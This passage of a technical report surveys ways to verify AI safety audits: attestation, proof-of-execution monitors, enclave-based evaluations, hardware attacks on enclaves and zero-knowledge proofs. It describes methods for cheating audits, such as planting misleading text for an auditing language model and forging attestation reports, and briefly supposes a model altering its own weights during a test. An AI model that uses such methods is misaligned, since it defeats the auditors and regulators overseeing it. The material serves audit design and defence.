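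An auditor can request the report over the established connection and require the free data field to depend on that connection's session key. The field can also cover a score if the software hashes the score's record together with the value derived from the session key. The 2026 paper on session attestation presents TLSLatch, which ties reports to individual connections without changing applications, certificates or TLS software.

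### Software that goes wrong after it starts

A launch measurement records what the machine loaded at the start, so it stays the same if the software later misbehaves. Some file formats for model weights can contain commands that run when a program loads the file. Suppose the company hides a command in its weights file that subtracts 45 from the count of harmful answers. The company commits to this file before the test, so the file's hash matches. The launch measurement also matches, because the test program started correctly. The hardware then signs a record that lists 16 harmful answers, although the model gave 61.

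An auditor can block this trick by requiring a format that stores only numbers, but other weaknesses remain. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites known security flaws in widely used machine-learning software. An attacker who exploits such a flaw might corrupt the weights in memory or make the program jump to code that it would not normally run. If a service chooses between several models, an attacker might also influence which one answers, without changing any model.

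### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence for three claims:

- The machine has a particular operation installed.
- The machine ran that operation when the auditor requested it.
- Only the latest run of that operation has modified the reported output.

Researchers have developed such proofs mainly for microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as sensors, where added hardware or built-in access controls can monitor the memory that holds the output. Server processors have no equivalent that works across manufacturers. A confidential virtual machine blocks access from outside but doesn't isolate the programs inside it from each other, so relying on it for these proofs would require a separate virtual machine for each operation.

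EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in 2026, does the watching in software. Suppose one virtual machine holds two classifiers, a large one that the auditor wants to test and a cheap one. EVOLVE works as follows:

1. Before deployment, an addition to the compiler rewrites the program so that almost every write to memory first goes through a small monitor. The exception is the stack, a separate area for short-lived variables. Calls to functions whose addresses the program looks up as it runs also go through the monitor.
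2. At startup, the TDX module hashes the firmware, which contains the monitor, and the firmware hashes the rewritten program. The auditor can compare both with reference values.
3. The auditor requests the large classifier and sends an input and a nonce. The monitor stores the input and marks the large classifier's code as the only code allowed to write the output. If both classifiers share a library, the monitor counts it as part of the large one for this run.
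4. For each write, the monitor checks where the data is going and which part of the program sent it.
5. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output, the nonce and four flags in the free data field, and requests a report.

The four flags record that the operation started, that it finished, that it made no forbidden write and that it made no forbidden call. If the low-compute classifier writes the output, the monitor sets the third flag to 0. The monitor blocks this write in the paper's main text but allows it in the appendix, and the flag changes in both versions. The auditor rejects the output unless all four flags are 1.

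The guarantee assumes that the hardware and the TDX module work correctly, and that the processor prevents programs from running data as code or altering their own code. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels (clues such as timing that reveal secrets). Developers also need the source code of every library, because EVOLVE must recompile it.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used F\*, a language for writing software together with proofs about it, to prove that the monitor's individual checks meet their specifications. The proofs do not cover the rest of the monitor, such as the part that identifies which code made a write. The monitor also has no rule about a model's weights. If a bug made the large classifier's own code overwrite its weights, all four flags would apparently stay at 1, unless the processor kept that memory read-only.

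With EVOLVE, answering a request and producing the evidence took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees, which classify an input using a series of yes-or-no questions. For small neural networks it took 2.13 times as long on average and 3.73 times as long in the worst case. The neural networks slowed down more because they make far more monitored writes, each of which takes about half a microsecond whatever the model. The largest increase was under 2 milliseconds.

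Total running time rose by less than 1%, which the paper's summary calls negligible, but that total includes about 2.5 seconds to start the virtual machine. A service that keeps its virtual machine running would start it only once, so the time per request is the better measure of its overhead. Compiling the program also took 15 to 18% longer.

These models are far smaller than the models behind chatbots. The largest, a set of 246 decision trees, took up 29 megabytes, and the largest neural network took up about 8. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 15 gigabytes, about 500 times as much as the trees.

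The main obstacle to using EVOLVE with language models may be the GPU rather than the models' size. EVOLVE's monitor can't see what a GPU writes to its own memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system, and EVOLVE so far handles only programs that run directly on the firmware. Size may matter less because wider networks do more arithmetic between writes. The widest networks in the tests took only 1.19 to 1.31 times as long with monitoring, and a language model's layers are wider still.

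The researchers suggest that EVOLVE could next support llama.cpp, a program that can run language models on ordinary processors. Until EVOLVE or a similar system works with GPUs, an auditor of a large chatbot can establish what the machine loaded and which files the program read, but has to rely on the program's security for everything afterwards.

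## Running the audit inside an enclave

Besides supporting a signed score, remote attestation lets the company and the auditor run an audit without showing each other their files. Both first check which software the enclave is running. The company then loads its secret model and the auditor loads its secret questions into the same enclave, and only the result has to come out. Several groups have built such systems since 2022, mostly testing them on small models or small sets of questions.

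### The first attempts

In *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (2022), Park, Kim and Lim ran a fairness test inside an Intel SGX enclave. Their system certifies a model that passes, and a customer can later check that a service uses the certified model. In 2024, the first version of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described the general task under the name "verifiable audits".

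OpenMined ran a pilot that year with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the institute hosted questions from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio, and Anthropic provided an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in its confidential mode. It used the small GPT-2 as the stand-in and only five rows of the dataset, so a leak would have harmed neither side. Trask and colleagues write that the pilot showed which security features organisations would still need before they risked real secrets.

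*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide agreement among researchers that secure infrastructure can give outsiders deeper access to models, but notes that the infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a complete procedure for language models, covering optional preparation of the model, the audit, and the public's use of the model afterwards.

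Each part begins by starting a fresh enclave from a public image. The enclave puts a new public key in its attestation report. Anyone who wants to send the enclave a secret file checks this report, then encrypts the file using that key so that only this enclave can open it.

The preparation quantises the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, because some enclaves have too little memory for the full version.

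1. The company sends its encrypted model to the enclave.
2. The enclave quantises the model and hashes both versions.
3. The hardware signs the two hashes together, and the enclave publishes the signed pair in a transparency log.
4. The company gets the small version back, encrypted.

The signed pair shows that the small model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, which matters if the company audits the small model and sells the full one.

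The audit works like this:

1. The company sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and questions.
2. The enclave runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, which protects the recorded hashes from malicious code on either side.
3. The test code returns a single overall score. The questions and answers stay inside.
4. The hardware signs the hash of the model and the hash of the test, tied to the score, and the enclave publishes the evidence in the log.
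5. The enclave shuts down.

The auditor shows the test code only to a regulator, never to the company, so a malicious program could try to leak information about the weights through the score. A percentage with two decimals has 10,001 possible values and can carry about 13 bits, a negligible part of a model with billions of weights. The auditor cannot recount the harmful answers. This is less of a problem than when the company does the grading, because the auditor wrote the grader, but a bug in the grader would be hard to notice.

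The paper's pseudocode is unsafe to implement as written. The hardware signs only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the score next to them unsigned, so a company could attach the same genuine report to a score of 1.6% or 0.6%. The main text describes the score as bound to the hashes, so the omission is probably a mistake. Schnabl and colleagues also left out protection against replayed reports, which they say a real system needs.

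The last part lets customers benefit from the audit:

1. A new enclave downloads the audit's evidence from the log and includes it in its own attestation report.
2. The company loads its model. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the evidence.
3. A customer checks the report and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

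A customer who got a harmful answer could use this statement to prove to a regulator which model wrote the answer. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the audited model. Both uses require the company to serve its customers from such enclaves.

### What the Cambridge prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time offered CPUs but no GPUs. They sent Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantised to 4 bits per weight, 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. XSum asks for summaries of news articles, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and ToxicChat contains real users' messages, including some attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

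They ran the same small model on two ordinary machines, one with the same number of processor cores as the enclave and one that cost the same per hour. They also ran the model at 16 bits per weight on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
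| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The first three columns used the same model, so their scores differ because of chance in the model's choice of words. On MMLU, this moved the score by four points. The 16-bit model did better than all three, partly because the small model often ignored the instruction to reply with a single letter. Leaving out the answers the grader could not read raises the enclave's score from 51.4% to 57.4%. For toxicity, 2.4% and 2.6% are 12 and 13 answers out of 500, too close to tell the models apart.

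The prototype skipped prompts that were too long for the model's settings. That is harmless in a prototype, but an auditor should agree on such a rule in advance, since a company could gain from choosing which prompts to skip.

According to the paper's introduction, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as a processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the table ($5.80 against $2.61), but the second doesn't, since $5.80 is about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The 21.7 figure is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's ($2.61 against $0.12), and the paper's discussion of trade-offs uses it that way.

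If the 1,000 answers in the chatbot test averaged 200 tokens, the prototype would need about 30 hours and $11.60 to write them. The GPU would need under 17 minutes and 24 cents. The difference in cost is negligible beside an audit that costs $300,000 or more, but the prototype is too slow for a long test or a large model.

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. They also suggest running the audit separately on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. This would make the score more credible but the model and the questions less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

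### A private model and private questions

Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that it had let outsiders test one of its models inside an enclave. The paper on the pilot, *Double Blind Evals*, followed in November. Trask and colleagues believe the pilot was the first time an enclave had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark from each other.

Two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with different sets of prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

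The two sides worked through PySyft, OpenMined's software:

1. The company gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the signed report and checks which software is running.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its files for the other to work with.
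5. Each side uploads the real files. It may black out secret parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff evaluated them, whereas in the Cambridge design only a score leaves the enclave. People could therefore judge difficult answers, and Google still never saw the questions. But the hardware's signature cannot cover the staff's judgements, so anyone else who relies on the score has to trust AVERI's grading.

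*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores or running times. Its overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. The pilot does provide evidence that a large company will put a proprietary model into such an arrangement.

Trask and colleagues admit that the evaluators could neither inspect all the code nor check all of it against the approved list, because running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The evaluators therefore could not fully rule out that the hidden code leaked the prompts. Trask and colleagues also admit that outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system builds, because each build needs a private signing key.

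The third gap is more serious for the kind of auditor this report considers. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report for a test of Google's model on Google's machines. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the user. That argument assumes the cloud provider has no particular interest in the result, but here the provider was also the company being audited. An evaluator could avoid much of the problem by using another company's cloud, or by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures directly.

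The paper also speculates that if a very advanced model tried to alter its own weights or the test software during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. An ordinary launch measurement would not detect the change, so the enclave would need a way to monitor the software while it runs.

According to Trask and colleagues, most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination between people, and the hardware's speed is no longer the main obstacle.

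### A language model that reads the company's files

A test program suits questions that have a score for an answer, but not questions such as whether the chatbot's code applies the safety filter that the company describes. A person could answer this by reading the code, but the company may not want to show it to anyone. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes that a language model in an enclave read the files and answer the auditor's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

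1. The company hashes each file and then hashes the list of hashes. This commits it to the files before anyone asks a question.
2. The company starts the enclave and gives it signed limits, for example 40 questions from the auditor and 50 requests for files per question.
3. The auditor checks the enclave's report and sends a true-or-false question. A second language model, on the auditor's side, can break a broad question into narrow ones.
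4. The model in the enclave lists, searches and reads files through the company's server. If a file's hash is not on the list, the enclave ends the audit.
5. Every request and reply adds a link to a hash chain, which both ends sign.
6. The model reaches an answer, and a simple filter blocks anything other than the four permitted words.
7. The auditor gets a signed certificate with the answer. The model's reasoning goes into a detailed record that only the company can decrypt.

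The limit on questions matters because a dishonest auditor could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Each answer is one of four options, so it reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that an auditor cannot reconstruct a 256-bit key, which is true within a single session. But at one bit per question, an auditor could get the whole key in seven sessions, so the limit has to apply to all of an auditor's sessions together.

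#### How well the model judged

Rowstron tried the system on the public code of 21 computer science projects, treating it as secret. The auditor's side had the paper describing each project and five questions:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production quality or a good prototype?
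- Does it implement its cryptography correctly?

Of the 42 answers to the first two questions, 37 were "yes". Rowstron looked into the other five and thought the model was right. In one project, for example, the source files were empty skeletons. Rowstron then repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each project, and all 42 answers were "no". The model was evidently good at telling whether a paper and a body of code belong together.

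It was much less consistent on the other three questions. These concern only the code, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the first two questions. On cryptography, the answers for five of the 21 projects switched between "yes" and "no". An auditor who asks such a question once is partly relying on luck, and Rowstron suggests asking for probabilities where a verdict is borderline.

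Rowstron also gave the code to Gemini CLI, a programming assistant with full access to the files. It agreed with all 42 of the system's answers to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the others. In three of those 11 cases, the system had answered "no" to the question about cryptography, but the assistant found no cryptography in the project. This check is weaker than it looks because the assistant used the same underlying model as the system and could see the verdicts it was judging.

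Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. A limit of 40 questions each would have cut short seven of the 21 audits.

These experiments test the model's judgement, not the enclave. Rowstron's processor lacked the necessary hardware, so software simulated the enclave and its attestation. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, so the files would have had to leave a real enclave to reach it. Rowstron describes a safer version that runs a small open model inside the enclave, but reports no results for it and expects its judgement to be worse.

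#### Files written to mislead the model

The company chooses the files the model reads, so a dishonest company could plant text that tells the model to overlook a problem. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit less accurate, and relies on deterrence. The company has to commit to its files before the audit starts and countersign the hash chain, so planting such text leaves signed evidence.

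The auditor cannot read this evidence, because the detailed record is encrypted for the company and the company also keeps the files. The auditor would first have to suspect something and then use a court or a contract clause to make the company open the record. The auditor could ask the model whether the files contain text of this kind, but the text was written to mislead that model, so the answer could be wrong.

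### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar system with more room for negotiation. The auditor and the company write a plan that lists the inputs, every step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either program code or a prompt for a particular open model. Both sides sign the plan, and the enclave runs only what is in it.

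In the post's worked example, an AI company is allowed to learn what share of a user's conversations concern work. One step checks that the company's question falls within the agreed scope. The model then sorts the conversations into work and personal, and further steps look for personal information and withhold results for small groups. The company receives only the totals.

The post also describes how a company can appeal when the model is wrong. Suppose the model flags a company's records for mentioning a public figure, but the name is really an internal product name. Within a limited time, the company can either make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and rerun the check, or propose a second question whose answer would show that the flag was a mistake. The enclave handles both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, so the company cannot use an appeal to change the rules.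 A public ledger records every accepted and rejected appeal, which would expose a company that kept trying until something passed.

According to the post, evidence always exists to refute a mistaken flag, so the two sides can tolerate a model that flags too much. This seems optimistic, since an innocent company may not have kept the relevant record. Appeals also correct only mistaken flags. If the model misses a real problem, nobody appeals, because the auditor never sees the data.

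Misleading inputs are a worse threat here than in Rowstron's remote version, because anyone can download an open model and test such inputs on it in private. The post suggests that the plan name several models and let the enclave choose one at random, so that a misleading input has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter to catch suspicious text, as long as the filter can only read the data and send back a few bits.

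One reader objected that data a company hands to the enclave is too easy to tamper with, and said the enclave should query the data centre itself. The post offers a partial remedy, in which an auditor with access to the company's systems connects the check to the real data and returns regularly to confirm that it is still connected. The authors have published working code that runs in a real enclave, but it is only a demonstration, since anyone can log in as either side and nobody has seriously tried to break it.

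### Looking inside the model

A model's answers do not always show what it can do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals, and discussed how they could do so securely. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, has since turned this idea into a design for enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the think tank's white paper and the tests that followed. Both work with Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in enclaves and supplied the platform for the tests.

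The white paper would give the auditor four kinds of limited access:

- copying activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers
- steering, which means changing those numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes
- seeing which "experts" the model uses, if it sends each token to a few of many smaller networks
- computing input gradients, which show how strongly each part of a prompt affects the answer.

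The weights never leave the enclave, and further controls restrict and record any data that does. These controls are necessary because activations reveal much more about a model than a single score does, and someone who collected enough of them might learn the company's secrets.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a closely matching design. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the layer that lets evaluators view the internals still has to be built and tested.

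Pour Demain has tested one piece of that layer. It ran vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The table gives times for a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name, alongside percentages for GLM-5.1.

| How the model ran | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
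|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step by step, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Step by step, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead for GLM-5.1 at 33–38%, but in their table the 38.3% belongs to the other model.

The slowdown comes mainly from the link between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between the two. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. A replay skips the code that copies activations, so vllm-lens turns the recording off. The processor then sends each instruction separately through the encrypted link.

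Confidential mode accounts for the smaller part of the slowdown. Copying activations in an enclave took 4.9 times as long as normal operation on an unprotected machine (2.168 seconds against 0.445), and it would still have taken 3.5 times as long without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could record most layers and run only the ones under examination step by step, but nobody has done this yet.

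OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announces a proposal for a pilot in Europe. Pour Demain and OpenMined presented the proposal in Brussels on 16 November, with staff of the EU's AI Office on the panel. Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September.

### What confidential GPUs cost now

Most newer figures are higher than the 5% that Trask and colleagues cite. In June, Tinfoil (2026) looked for earlier tests and found almost none beyond single GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For the next generation, Blackwell, it found only NVIDIA's assurance of "nearly identical throughput".

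Phala, which also sells confidential computing, tested a Blackwell GPU, the B300, in the same month. In confidential mode, ordinary language models generated 13–22% fewer tokens per second, and mixture-of-experts models up to 25% fewer. A 25% loss makes a job take a third longer. The slowdown seems to grow with faster hardware, since the same software lost about 10% of its speed on a smaller GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, and about 26% on the B300. A faster GPU shortens the calculation but not the transfer over the encrypted link, so the transfer takes up a larger share of the time.

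The software around the model also adds overhead. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that attests to the processor and GPU, encrypts the connection to the user and keeps verifiable logs. With Llama-3-8B on an H100, these functions added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's work on each request, on top of the overhead of the confidential hardware. Hashing the model and data, as PAL\*M does, adds more.

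These figures are all acceptable for an audit. If the chatbot test takes 17 minutes on an ordinary GPU, losing a quarter of the speed would lengthen it to about 22 minutes. Loading a model is also slower. Phala needed 287 seconds to load one with 120 billion parameters, but a test loads its model only once. The slowdowns matter more to a company that wants to serve all its customers from enclaves, as the last part of the Cambridge design requires.

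### Models too large for one GPU

The H100 in the Google pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, it can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because running the model also takes memory. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once, and they expected larger models to need shrinking first.

That limit has since changed. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 needs about 744 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight H200s of 141 gigabytes each. The 6.7% overhead in normal operation shows that a protected server can run a model of this size at a reasonable speed.

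Still larger models need several servers. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters would fill at least three, before counting its working memory. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of this kind and name encrypted links between many machines as their next goal. The auditor would then have to check a report from every processor and GPU and confirm that they all belong to the cluster that ran the test. Until someone builds such a system, a company with a model that large could offer only a shrunken copy for an audit in an enclave, and the auditor would need another way to check how closely the copy behaves like the original.

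## Trust in the hardware, and proofs that do without it

The fifth premise, that the hardware is sound, breaks down into three conditions:

1. Nobody but the processor can use its signing key, and the processor signs only true statements about the software it loaded.
2. Nobody outside the enclave can alter its memory during the test. If the questions or the model are secret, nobody can read that memory either.
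3. The manufacturer issues certificates only for keys inside genuine chips.

The first condition has to hold from the day the factory makes the chip, because anyone who copied the key last year can sign a false report today. A company with a copied key could invent 1,000 answers, write the expected launch measurement into a report and sign it, and all ten of the auditor's checks would pass.

### When the audited company owns the machine

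Chip makers designed server enclaves for customers who rent machines from a cloud company and don't want its administrators to read their data. The cloud company gains little from any one customer's files, would lose business if its staff stole them, and keeps its servers behind locked doors.

A company that runs its own audit wants a good score, and it may also own the machine the audit runs on. Its staff could then open the case and work on the hardware for months without witnesses. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft design for checking AI treaties between rival states, adds that attackers can rehearse on identical machines and touch the real one only when the attack works reliably.

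In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain keys that let them sign forged Intel attestation reports. Intel and AMD both replied that their guarantees do not cover physical attacks. *Fabricked* (2026) showed that someone who controls a server's host software could forge attestation reports on AMD processors without physical access. AMD released firmware patches in April 2026.

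The forged Intel reports came from a machine that counted as fully up to date. They also undermined the evidence from GPUs, because the processor's report ties a GPU to its machine. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check while running the GPU's work with no protection.

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand.

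The makers stated the limit in advance, but Schneier is right about how people use the technology. Chuang and colleagues found several services that rely on enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. An auditor who tests a company on the company's own hardware relies on them for the same reason.

I doubt that many companies would attack their own hardware for a better score on a safety test. Forging a report takes skilled people who keep quiet, and nobody could pass it off as a mistake. An enclave on the company's own machine therefore still catches accidents and casual cheating. It is weak evidence only if the company has the motive and patience for such an attack.

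### Keeping the company away from the machine

The simplest remedy is to run the test on a machine that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the score. The company then controls neither the hardware nor the host software, so it would need the provider's help to exploit either weakness.

The company may dislike this arrangement because its weights would sit on another firm's server, protected only by the enclave. Neutral providers are also scarce. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models and have invested in other developers. In the Google DeepMind pilot, the provider was also the audited company.

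The auditor also has to know that the test ran at the neutral site. An attestation report shows who made the chip and what it loaded, but not where the chip is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by checking a machine's location or by listing processors known to be in secure buildings. If a company signed a false report with a key from its own server, the auditor would reject the report because that server would not be on the list.

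For such a list to be reliable, the provider has to remove every chip that it retires or sells, and should add only chips that came straight from the factory. The auditor also has to trust whoever maintains the list.

If the test must run at the company's site, the auditor can have people guard the machine. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, with guards of diverse backgrounds if necessary. Tamper-evident seals are only an extra layer, because Cankaya doubts that they alone will stop a very capable attacker in the near future.

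Guarding has to begin before the company is first alone with the machine, because a key copied then would still work later. For a small test, an auditor could buy the server, install it in a locked cage and take it away afterwards. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that cameras and cages deter a rogue employee in ordinary cases, but expects a state that wants to break a treaty to go much further. Guards also can't stop the company from exploiting a firmware flaw over the network.

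### Patches, several manufacturers and open chips

Patches work well against firmware flaws, because an AMD chip's signature shows its firmware version and the auditor can reject signatures from firmware older than the patch. After the update, the chip signs with a new key that has its own certificate.

Auditors need to reassess older reports after such a patch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, eight months before the patches came out. An audit on an AMD machine during those months could have passed every check available at the time. If the audited company ran the host software, the auditor should treat the report from that audit as much weaker evidence than it seemed.

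Patches can't help if somebody has copied the key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) can fix the weakness in current chips. Intel can withdraw the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but it has to know which chip, and a company that copied its own chip's key has no reason to report it. New certificates for every chip would help only briefly, since an owner with physical access could copy the new keys too.

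Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. Suppose the auditor accepts a score only if three kinds of enclave agree on it, and the company has an independent 10% chance of defeating each one. The company could then forge all three reports with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the model and the questions would be held in three places, and the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Using several manufacturers therefore suits a test with public questions and a public model much better than one where both are secret.

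The chances of breaking into each brand of processor are not really independent. Chuang and colleagues used the same equipment against both Intel's and AMD's processors, so a company with physical access to one brand can probably break into the other. Using processors from several manufacturers protects better against flaws like Fabricked, which affected only AMD. The models also run on GPUs, and if these all come from NVIDIA, the reports still share a point of failure.

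Another option is to make the chips open to inspection. Gloria Z calls the opacity of hardware the biggest problem with enclaves, and points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra that publish designs for security chips. Some of these designs are already in commercial products.

Even when a chip's design is open, somebody still has to show that the factory built the chip from it. The design doesn't show who created the chip's secret key either, and anyone who can certify keys on the manufacturer's behalf could produce valid reports for any software without owning a chip. An open design also doesn't stop the chip's owner from attacking it physically. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that custom chips for verification are six to ten years away.

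### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince the auditor that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. In the chatbot test, the company would commit to its weights and then prove, for each prompt, that a model with those weights gave the answer it reported. The auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer and doesn't have to trust the machine that ran the model or the software on it, because a false answer would not have a valid proof.

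Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems therefore rely on sumcheck, a procedure that checks a long sum without adding it up. A toy example has four terms, 2, 5, 1 and 7, which add up to 15. The company labels them with two binary digits, x and y, and finds a formula that gives each term:

g(x, y) = 2 − x + 3y + 3xy

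So g(0,0) = 2, g(0,1) = 5, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 7. The company commits to the terms and claims they add up to 15.

1. The company adds the formulas for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7 + x. The auditor tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 7 + 8 = 15, as claimed.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 10. The company's formula gives 17.
3. The company sends the formula for x = 10, which is −8 + 33y. The auditor tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets −8 + 25 = 17, which agrees.
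4. The auditor picks a random y, say 6, and gets 190.
5. The company uses its commitment to prove that g(10, 6) really is 190.

If the company claimed 16, it would have to send a false formula in step 1, because the true one gives 15. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value at nearly every x the auditor might pick. The company then has to justify that wrong value in the next round, and the last step almost certainly reveals the false claim.

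Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so the random numbers can come from a vast range. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The company can derive the random numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages, so that anyone can check the proof later. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the company proves that each input appears with its output in a table that both sides know.

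#### What the proof leaves out

The proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the company still sees the questions because it needs them to compute the answers. An enclave is better for an auditor that wants to keep its questions secret. With a proof, the auditor also has to grade the answers itself or have the company prove the grading too, which takes a lot of computation if the grader is another language model.

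A proof also doesn't show that the model is what the company calls it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one, and the proof still verifies. This matters more to a customer who pays for a large model than to an auditor, whose score remains correct for the weights the company committed to.

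Mistakes in the proof software are a bigger worry. Xia and colleagues tested the public code of zkLLM, one of the best-known systems, and found that it accepted a proof after they changed the values of the weights, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. An auditor who relied on it would have learned only that some model of the right shape gave the answer. With proofs, the auditor no longer has to trust the chip maker, but still needs someone to examine the program that checks the proofs.

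Many proof systems also rely on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect them. Systems based on hash functions are probably safer. Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds on one block of a language model. The hash-based proof took about a third less time to make but was seven times larger.

#### What proofs cost

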